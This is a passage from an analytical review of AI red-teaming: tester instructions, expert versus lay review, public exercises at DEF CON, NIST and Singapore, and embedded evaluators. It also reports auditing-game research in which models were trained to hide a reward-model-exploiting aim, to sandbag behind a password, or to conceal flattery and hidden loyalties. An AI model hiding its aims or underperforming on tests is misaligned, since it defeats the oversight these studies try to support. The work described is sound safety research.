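Weidinger and colleagues also changed what testers were looking for. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining a rule to break, a level of aggression, a type of use (such as looking up information) and, for some rules, a demographic group. Testers picked the topic themselves.

This made it possible to check combinations of race and gender. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but it did so more readily for some combinations, including some groups of women of colour. If all the testers had chosen their own targets, they might not have covered the combinations evenly enough to reveal this.

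The researchers then compared their conversations with those from Anthropic in 2022 and from a public contest at DEF CON in 2023, where testers had more freedom. They used software to sort nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 themes. Their own testers had mostly covered race, gender and medicine, as instructed. The freer testers had not obviously searched more widely, as they also clustered, in areas that their organisers had not singled out. Anthropic's workers often asked for help with malicious acts, and many DEF CON contestants asked about the model's training and got refusals.

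The comparison also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Advice and recommendations was the most common theme, accounting for 954 of these 3,165 conversations (30%). In the three sets of red-teaming conversations, only 88 of 11,626 (less than 1%) were on that theme. Users had a different model and could do things that testers couldn't, such as upload documents, so instructions can't explain the whole gap. Even so, testers in both structured and open exercises seem to have largely overlooked the kind of conversation that users flagged most.

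Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of instructions, because the models, testers and dates also differed. Feffer and colleagues tried to hold everything else constant. Their review had found that instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and that some defined harm at length while others didn't define it at all. They took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. They adapted each set to three types of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) and wrote three versions for each type. One version named only the broad type, one a narrower category, and one a specific harm within that category. This produced 45 sets of instructions.

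A language model then wrote 100 attacks for each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models, refining it automatically. That made 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| How specifically the instructions named the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
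| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of what to look for | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for specificity hide differences between types of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm directs attackers to areas where models have the strongest safeguards. If so, a lower success rate may not make the testing less useful to the developer, because every failure counts equally toward the rate, while one failure involving a severe harm could matter more than five mild ones.

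The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain. The researchers assigned the level of specificity, but the examples and definitions came with the original five documents, so instructions with examples may have worked better for some other reason. Five documents are also a small sample, even if a model generates many attacks from them. The same patterns did appear when the researchers repeated the simulation with a more advanced model as the attacker.

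The main caveat is that the attackers were models, not people. Unlike models, people get bored with repeated attacks, skim long instructions, ask the organiser what a rule means and respond to pay, as the workers in *Beat the Machine* did. A definition of harm that makes a model's attacks tamer might help a person notice a problem they would otherwise miss. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that tightly structured instructions may prevent specialists from using what they know. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace studies with human participants, and the results are not yet a good reason for an organiser to drop definitions from a handbook.

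One of their conclusions probably does apply to people. An exercise may turn up few failures of some kind because the instructions never directed anyone towards them. For example, Anthropic's data contains no attacks involving code, so it can't be used to tell whether the models would have written harmful programs.

### Knowing how to find a flaw and how to recognise it

Some flaws take no special knowledge to find. Lay workers could find hateful web pages and recognize them as hateful, and with the right incentives they did both cheaply.

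Other flaws are easy to provoke but hard to recognise. Anybody can ask a chatbot how to build a bomb, but Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that judging the answer takes knowledge of weapons, and they did not know whether their workers had it. A layperson who gets a detailed but useless answer is likely to report a success. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* remarked that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", and practitioners were unsure whether to count a reply that engaged with a dangerous request but gave no usable information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators gave harm ratings as much as 100 points apart to prompts that meant the same thing in different words, apparently in response to how alarming the text sounded.

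Testers can also miss a flaw because they don't know the subject. A researcher on Wan and colleagues' team labelled 1,040 model responses by hand. The team noticed that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Lay reviewers will therefore raise false alarms in some subjects and miss real failures in others.

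Automated judges don't remove the difficulty. Wan and colleagues applied eight of them to the same 1,040 responses from two models. All eight agreed that 918 responses were not successful attacks and that ten were. They split over the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had counted as successful. One judge found the first model more vulnerable and another found the second more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between them. Those labels came from one person and are an imperfect standard, but a developer would still need someone qualified to review the disputed responses, because most of the apparent successes were among them.

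Finding a third group of flaws takes knowledge, because only someone familiar with a situation would think of testing it. Medicine has many of these flaws. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested versions of ChatGPT with realistic clinical cases. Of the 1,504 responses to their 376 prompts, 20.1% were inappropriate. Six medically trained reviewers went back over the responses. A layperson would struggle to write such a case, let alone spot a subtle error in the reply. The organisers did not recruit a lay group, so nobody knows how many of the same errors patients would have provoked by asking about their own symptoms.

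The medical study also suggests that experts need to test again when a model is updated. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 21.5% got inappropriate responses from later versions. GPT-4 had a lower overall error rate than GPT-3.5, at 16% compared with 25.8%, but some of its errors were new.

Developers might try to simulate the missing knowledge. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated attacker that adopts invented identities, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home parent. These identities made its attacks more varied and more successful. However, the paper cautions that such personas can be stereotyped and are far from real expertise and experience. A model playing a pharmacist can only raise concerns that it already associates with pharmacists.

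When flaws are hard to recognise but not to trigger, an organiser can combine a lay crowd with expert reviewers. Weidinger and colleagues did something similar, having medical professionals and fact-checkers judge the conversations that touched on their fields. This approach works because a paid study keeps every conversation, including those in which the tester noticed nothing wrong, whereas a bounty or report form receives only what somebody has recognised as a failure.

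## Experiments on how much access testers have

Expert reviewers can only judge what testers' conversations contain, and some flaws rarely appear there. For example, a chatbot might give candid feedback on everyone's work except that of researchers at one company, whom it always praises. Most people could use it for years without noticing the bias.

To find out how often testers miss such flaws, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask other people to find it. The organisers of these auditing games can count the misses because they know what they planted, whereas nobody knows how many flaws a real product has. They can also vary what the auditors can see.

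### A model with a concealed aim

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers, and the language model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents that described such errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors. It went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this aim.

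Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and search its training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke behaviour that would reveal the aim, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that a person can label. The fourth team had only black-box access and did not find the aim.

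Anyone might notice chocolate in a fish soup recipe and report it. The developer could then train the model to keep chocolate out of soup, but the aim that led the model to add it would remain. People with black-box access may therefore report symptoms of a flaw without finding its cause.

Four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which of them mattered more. The data may have been unusually helpful, since it included documents about the errors that the model exploited, and a real developer's data will rarely describe a flaw so plainly.

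### Later games with more models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) planted a different flaw, sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is during a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. One group of researchers prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

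A second group, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could prompt the models, read transcripts and use probes to check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still misjudged three models.

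Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the scores alone are weak evidence of which kind of access is best. Transcripts and prompting misled the auditors because the honest models' strange habits looked suspicious, and those habits also set off the probes. Further training worked better. A single correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full ability. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify sandbagging, but a developer could still use it to remove sandbagging without knowing whether there was any.

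In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test by using an AI auditor instead of people. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess to it in two ways, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

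With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs, but some behaviours were easy to find. In 60 of 64 runs, it identified models that withheld information from users who might harm animals. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached also appeared in ordinary answers, where a crowd would probably spot them.

The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them examines the model's internals. They use a helper model to write a varied batch of inputs and send them in formats that a chat window doesn't normally offer, such as raw text for the model to continue. When the auditor had the same formats without the helper, it did no better than with chat alone. The auditor never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

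Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often got them to admit to faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads.

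The biased feedback in the opening example was one of the 14 behaviours. Chat rarely exposed it and the internal tools did not help, but one of the helper-assisted tools exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Among testers with black-box access, those who can control the format of the input, send hundreds of messages and automate the work can find much more than those typing into an app. Seeing a model's written reasoning helps too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits of models with planted clinical biases succeeded more often when the models mentioned the bias in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Knowing what to look for may matter even more. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors with black-box access missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured.

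The games consistently show that a tester who can only prompt a model and read its replies will miss many planted flaws. Their results differ on whether looking inside the model solves the problem. This may be because Marks's three successful teams had the training data, while the AI auditor in *AuditBench* did not. Skilled people may also use internal tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to turn good evidence into the right guess.

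It is also unclear how well planted flaws represent real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think the flaws they planted may be easier to find than flaws that develop by accident and are spread more widely through a model. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to find, because they trained the models directly to hide the flaw.

### The argument against black-box audits

Before any of these games, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than send a model prompts and read its answers. An auditor with only this black-box access sees a small sample of the answers a model could give and can say little about the rest. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, so a good filter may hide an unsafe model. Someone with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to cause a failure,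 examine the model's internal activity, and train it further to see what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the results of internal tests, to help them decide where to look.

The auditing games provide reasonable evidence for giving testers access to training data and letting them train the model further, and weaker evidence for letting them examine the model's internal activity. None of the games tests whether auditors do better after reading a company's internal documents.

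Developers have reasons to refuse deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. If each outsider had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance of a leak would be 0.6% with six outsiders and 63% with a thousand. Deep access also costs money, because someone has to provide secure computers, screen the auditors and answer their questions.

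Casper and colleagues proposed limiting these risks by having auditors run their analyses remotely, without being able to copy the weights, or work on the company's premises under a legal agreement. These precautions are practical for a dozen people but would be very hard to extend to everyone who answers an open call.

Another reply is that most attackers also have only black-box access. If a thousand skilled people can't jailbreak a model by typing, criminals who type will probably struggle too. This is a good defence of crowdsourced red-teaming as a test for jailbreaks and prompt injections, although criminals can keep trying for longer than a competition lasts. The defence doesn't cover models whose weights are stolen or published. It also doesn't cover sandbagging or a concealed aim, which can do harm without anyone attacking the model.

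### What the public cannot see

Even an excellent tester with a public account lacks several things that a developer's staff have or could arrange, and each absence tends to make a particular kind of flaw harder to find.

| What the public lacks | What testers may miss |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Harm during development, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor |
| A view of internal use | Weak company procedures, such as an internal agent running where no monitor is watching |
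| Training data | The cause of a failure, such as thousands of copies of a leaflet with the wrong dose |
| Filter settings | Which component failed, or an unsafe model behind a filter that happens to work |
| Logs of other people's conversations | Patterns across users, such as slightly worse loan advice for people with foreign names |
| High query limits | Rare failures |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Dangerous abilities that the model normally conceals by refusing |

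Query limits can keep testers from finding rare flaws. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 replies. A tester who sends 100 messages a day would wait an average of 1,000 days to see one, while a service that answers ten million messages a day would produce about 100 of them daily. Users would encounter the flaw long before most testers did, but each would see only one bad answer, and only someone with the logs could tell that the answers came from the same flaw.

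Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A developer could raise query limits for people who register, or tell testers how it had set its filters, which participants in the DEF CON event with OLMo did not know. Testers would also learn more from a version that never refuses, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model has a dangerous ability. But removing safeguards is riskier, because that version could also help somebody build a weapon.

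### Deeper access for fewer people

For several years, developers that wanted outside help before a release invited selected organisations to test a nearly finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have assessed early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups examined risks including deception and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

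Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers this insufficient. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo cites the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says testing a finished model could not have caught it because the problem arose much earlier.

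Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in getting more access, but its reasoning about timing is sound because a test that starts just before release can't prevent harm during development.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got earlier access in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

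In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to having bank examiners work inside the banks they oversee.

OpenAI followed in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names four organisations, each with its own task. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the inner workings of models,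 will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

METR's task at OpenAI is the most relevant to whether outsiders find what staff miss. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

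These arrangements give outsiders less freedom than employees have. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators employee-level access.

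#### Limits on publication

Embedded assessors have to negotiate what they publish, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a public chatbot can post it online the same day. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. In its report on the four companies earlier that year, however, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from cases it noted. Research speed may be a more sensitive subject than misbehaving models, so companies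 could redact less from reports about flaws.

OpenAI's terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce's staff will test at least one. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both can explain publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce's complete findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management can't keep them entirely to itself.

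A developer can still learn about a flaw, because it sees the evidence before any redaction. But redaction makes it harder for everyone else to check whether the assessors found something important, or whether the developer fixed it.

#### Vetted programmes

Anthropic offers a wider group of outsiders more access than a public account gives, but less than they would have working in its office. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes a programme that lets vetted security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards. The first of its three tiers covers defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply. The second adds authorised attacks on computer systems and is open only to organisations. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group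 that tests systems such as power grids and flight control.

Partners in an earlier Anthropic programme used the company's models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in other people's software between April and July 2026. This is good evidence that vetted experts can do valuable work with less restricted models, but it doesn't show how many flaws they found in the models themselves. Vetting by past record also excludes beginners and experts in fields other than security.

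#### Six people or six thousand

A small embedded team can do better than a large crowd when a flaw is invisible from outside. If six embedded assessors work independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a model's hidden goal, there is a 47% chance that at least one finds it. A crowd of six thousand has no chance if the goal never affects the answers they see. Crowds have the advantage when a flaw takes uncommon knowledge to recognise, because six people can cover only a few languages and professions.

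Embedded assessors may also be able to tell whether a finding is new, if they can search internal test results and ask the staff who ran the tests. Developers could let them check the crowd's reports in the same way and publish how many were new.

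## Public exercises run by governments and nonprofits

A public exercise, usually organised by a nonprofit or government agency, gives dozens or thousands of people a short time with a chat window, whereas a handful of embedded assessors get weeks or months inside a company. Six public exercises held in the United States and Singapore between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises outside testing of AI, helped run four of them. How much anyone could learn from these exercises depended mainly on what the organisers counted as a finding and who could see it.

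### DEF CON 2023: eight unnamed models

The first large exercise nearly didn't happen. AI Village, the group that runs AI events at DEF CON, had interested a few developers in the idea by late 2022. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, people began publicising its failures, and the developers lost interest. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* says that colleagues at the companies understood the plan, but that lawyers and communications staff thought the organisers wanted to join in the criticism. The organisers gave up in January 2023. A trial with college students that March and support from the White House brought the companies back.

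Eight developers took part: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Under the negotiated conditions, participants would not know whose model they were using, and the organisers would wait six months before disclosing the findings.

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested the models over two and a half days. They included 220 students whom SeedAI, one of the organisers, had flown in from 18 states. Each person had about 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or describe a US law that doesn't exist. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides from the organisers, counts 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes and judges accepted 2,702 of them, or 42%. (The slides give 45% without explaining the difference.)

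Participants had 50 minutes and mostly chose tasks that were quick to try and easy to check. The credit card number and faulty arithmetic tasks made up 23% of the conversations. Only 414 conversations, about 2%, tested whether a model would do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English. Another 191 tested whether a model became inconsistent in trying to avoid bias against minorities. These samples are too small to show much about how well eight models would perform in those areas.

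Long conversations may have narrowed the search further. Accepted submissions took 8.7 turns on average, compared with 10.3 for all conversations. AI Village recommends limiting the number of turns in easier tasks so that people try many different ideas instead of spending a long conversation on one.

Grading took many people. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, one of the organisers could triage the submissions alone but lacked the cultural background to grade several of them, and he concluded that no one person could grade them all. The rehearsal also needed about one grader for every five participants. At that ratio, DEF CON's roughly 200 laptops would have required some 40 graders at a time.

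In their 2024 transparency report, the organisers wrote that the most successful methods looked much like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority on a subject (summary reprinted in OODA Loop, *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, 2024). They inferred that honest users may accidentally steer a model into a wrong answer, for example by mentioning their own opinions before asking a question. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched the harmfulness of the request and did not push the users towards more extreme views.

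These findings are about chatbots in general, but a developer can only fix its own. The published conversations don't show which company's model produced them. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection, so the 42% average may be far from the rate for any one of them. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders also can't check whether the company responsible for a problem found in 2023 has fixed it.

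The companies may have learned more. Alan Mislove, an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the organisers would give the companies the data so they could improve their models. He also wrote that the event had shown how outside red-teaming can identify "novel AI risks", although the organisers were still analysing the results. The organisers' slides and report summary do not identify any flaw that was new to a developer or any change a developer made. But the organisers may have had little choice about anonymity, because the companies would probably have stayed away without it.

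### DEF CON 2024: one model and a demand for evidence

The following year, the organisers used a single model that everyone could identify, OLMo. According to CSET (2024), participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce a bad answer, rather than find single prompts that produced one. The 495 participants wrote 200 reports, or two for every five people, whereas participants in 2023 had submitted nearly three conversations each.

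A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, compared the reports with OLMo's model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The panel could change the card during the event. The card contained claims that no model could meet, including that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, so that participants would have something to disprove. This probably made flaws easier to find than they would be in a product whose maker promised less.

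A report had to describe something important, support it with evidence and show that it contradicted the model card. McGregor and colleagues, who organised and judged the event, compare judging the reports to peer review. The judges made the quickest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage because the flaw was insignificant, often a single jailbreak of a known kind. The software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could hide unsuccessful attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

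Most of the hackers had never collected this sort of evidence, and the rejections frustrated some of them. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. The smaller bounty gave people a sense of progress, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

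One security engineer resented the early rejections, earned some $50 bounties, and then resented the stricter rule that followed. After several conversations with the judges, he documented two systematic flaws for $500 each and won another $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 altogether, almost a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have got that far without both the early payments and the stricter rule.

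Reading the participants' 200 reports also led the judges to discover a problem that no participant had reported, the permissive filter setting that made jailbreaks easier. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a guaranteed refusal itself. Many reports therefore reflected the way the event had connected the two programs, and some of those jailbreaks might have failed against a stricter setup.

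McGregor and colleagues, several of whom work at OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute, also state that participants found jailbreaks that the institute's safety programme had not accounted for. They did not publish a list of the jailbreaks they already knew about. They expected the next versions of OLMo and its filter to benefit from the findings.

### One report from discovery to change

The finding that OLMo readily gave legal advice is better documented publicly than most because both the judges and the finder, CSET research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer, wrote about it. According to CSET, he began by trying to jailbreak the model, as he would with any new one, and earned a bounty after the judges suggested improvements to his report. On the second day, the organisers added a harder category that required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples. Shea-Blymyer did not understand how a flaw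 differed from the vulnerabilities he was used to finding, so he asked an organiser, who referred him to a blog post and a paper. He concluded that he should attack the model card rather than the model.

He then looked for a use that the card seemed to allow and that could cause harm, and settled on legal advice. He first tried to get OLMo to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked, but he had to read every reply closely to judge whether it was wrong. He avoided this by asking about laws he had invented. Any summary of a law that doesn't exist must be false, so he could recognise the failures without legal training.

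Eight of his prompts reliably produced false information. OLMo was slow to respond, so he stopped there and submitted a report with statistics for each prompt. The judges replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more.

The judges may have wanted more examples because eight failures leave the true failure rate uncertain. If a model fails on all of eight randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. If it fails on all of 20, that lower limit rises to 86%. But Shea-Blymyer kept the prompts that worked rather than choosing them at random, so the extra 12 mainly showed that the failure did not depend on a few lucky examples.

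The institute then added to the card a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person. Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission.

His report might easily have failed without an organiser to explain the task and a judge to tell him what was missing. McGregor and colleagues think the event would not have succeeded without staff who could talk to participants and resolve problems case by case. A company that receives reports through a web form would have to pay people to do this work.

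McGregor and colleagues also claim that the new warning makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat incidents in which lawyers filed invented cases. They did not measure this, and a lawyer who doesn't check citations may not read model cards either. They point out that while the institute disclaimed legal advice after somebody showed that it was unsafe, a general-purpose model has countless other uses that nobody has tested. A developer could instead list the uses it has evidence for and treat everything else as unsupported. This wouldn't prevent misuse, but users would know what the developer had checked.

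### A national pilot and a report that never appeared

DEF CON attracts people who like breaking things, and in September and October 2024 NIST tried to reach a wider group through a pilot of ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Humane Intelligence ran the online red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper by the organisers, describes three tasks. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

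Spoilers are convenient to test because almost anybody can recognise one, and organisers can show a successful attack to the public without teaching anyone to do damage. But a spoiler is hardly a serious harm, and a model that doesn't reveal the ending of a film may still reveal medical records.

NIST was mainly trying out a way to measure AI systems. It combined the red-teaming with model tests and trials of ordinary use, and used both expert annotators' judgements and users' impressions. NIST (2025) concluded that the combination could give useful indications of how a system behaves. This conclusion is about the method and does not establish that the 457 participants told the developers anything new.

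Humane Intelligence and an undisclosed US government partner chose testers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at the CAMLIS security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. One tester describes in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, working with the others to exploit four systems, including one that generated video avatars. The testers worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories of risk taken from a NIST framework. They also assessed whether the framework was useful for red-teaming.

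The testers wrote up the vulnerabilities they found, but the same participant reported in *unofficial publication* (2025) that their report was never published. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 participants found 139 ways to make the systems misbehave. The article cites several people who told *WIRED* that officials withheld the findings to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and its parent agency, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

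The participant's posts are good evidence that the report did not appear, but the explanation comes from unnamed sources. The explanation is plausible because the participant dates the decision to January 2025, when the administration changed. The new administration's AI plan, published that July, nevertheless called for this kind of red-teaming. It also called for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from the NIST framework.

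The four companies may still have benefited, since the participant met engineers from Microsoft, Meta and other developers at the event and information could have reached them in conversation. But other companies with similar products could not learn from the 139 findings, and nobody outside could check how many were new or whether anyone fixed them. The organisers presented the exercise at the same conference a year later, in a short paper that described its design but did not list the vulnerabilities.

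### Singapore's exercises in Asian languages

Most red-teaming takes place in English and concentrates on North American and European concerns. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The experts tested four models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, for cultural bias in English and in a language of each country. They saw only the models' codenames. The organisers told them to write as an ordinary user would and gave more points for finding bias with fewer prompts.

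IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives an example of how local knowledge helps testers spot bias. A tester asked the model for a conversation among three named Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester recognised these as local stereotypes about race and vice, which a reader from elsewhere might easily miss. But one reply is weak evidence, because those three names would match the stereotypes one time in six if the model assigned them at random.

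Testers flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them. They accepted 49.2% of the English replies (408 of 829) and 67.2% of those in regional languages (927 of 1,380). IMDA calls these percentages success rates. It suggests the models' safeguards may be weaker in languages other than English, but warns that the results are only indicative.

The percentages can't show how often the models failed, because they leave out every reply that testers chose not to flag. For example, if testers try 100 prompts in English, flag 40 replies and have 20 accepted, the acceptance rate is 50%. If they then try 100 prompts in Thai, flag 15 replies and have 10 accepted, the rate rises to 67%, even though the model produced half as many accepted failures in Thai.

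The graders also differed. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English replies, while an annotator from each country graded the replies in that country's language. The gap of 18 percentage points is too large to dismiss as luck, but it could partly reflect more lenient annotators or testers who were more fluent in their own languages. IMDA describes annotation as the hardest part of the project. Annotators ran short of time and disliked choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases. In one such case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, and a model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as biased, but IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

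Some prompts practically forced a biased answer by asking which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspected that the models might pick whichever group was named first. Repeating the question with the order reversed would help to distinguish bias against a group from a tendency to choose the first option.

An online exercise that December allows a rough comparison between invited experts and a larger group. Its 308 participants, from seven countries, flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 61% of them, compared with 60% for the experts. The experts flagged far more per person, about 41 each in half a day compared with ten each over 12 days. The similar acceptance rates suggest that organisers can use a wider group without getting a higher rate of false alarms, at least for cultural bias, but they don't show whether the two groups found the same problems.

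IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This was one reason it preferred failures that a single prompt could produce. Developers could use a benchmark to check each new model without assembling the experts again, so the exercise could be useful even if it did not lead directly to a fix.

#### The 2026 exercise

Singapore's second exercise, in January 2026, largely avoided arguments about what counts as harmful. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps leak a hidden piece of text, and a computer could check whether they had obtained it. Each tester had three hours to attempt the same seven challenges in English and in a regional language. The apps ran on one of two relatively small models, one from Google and the other from AI Singapore.

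IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded for four kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
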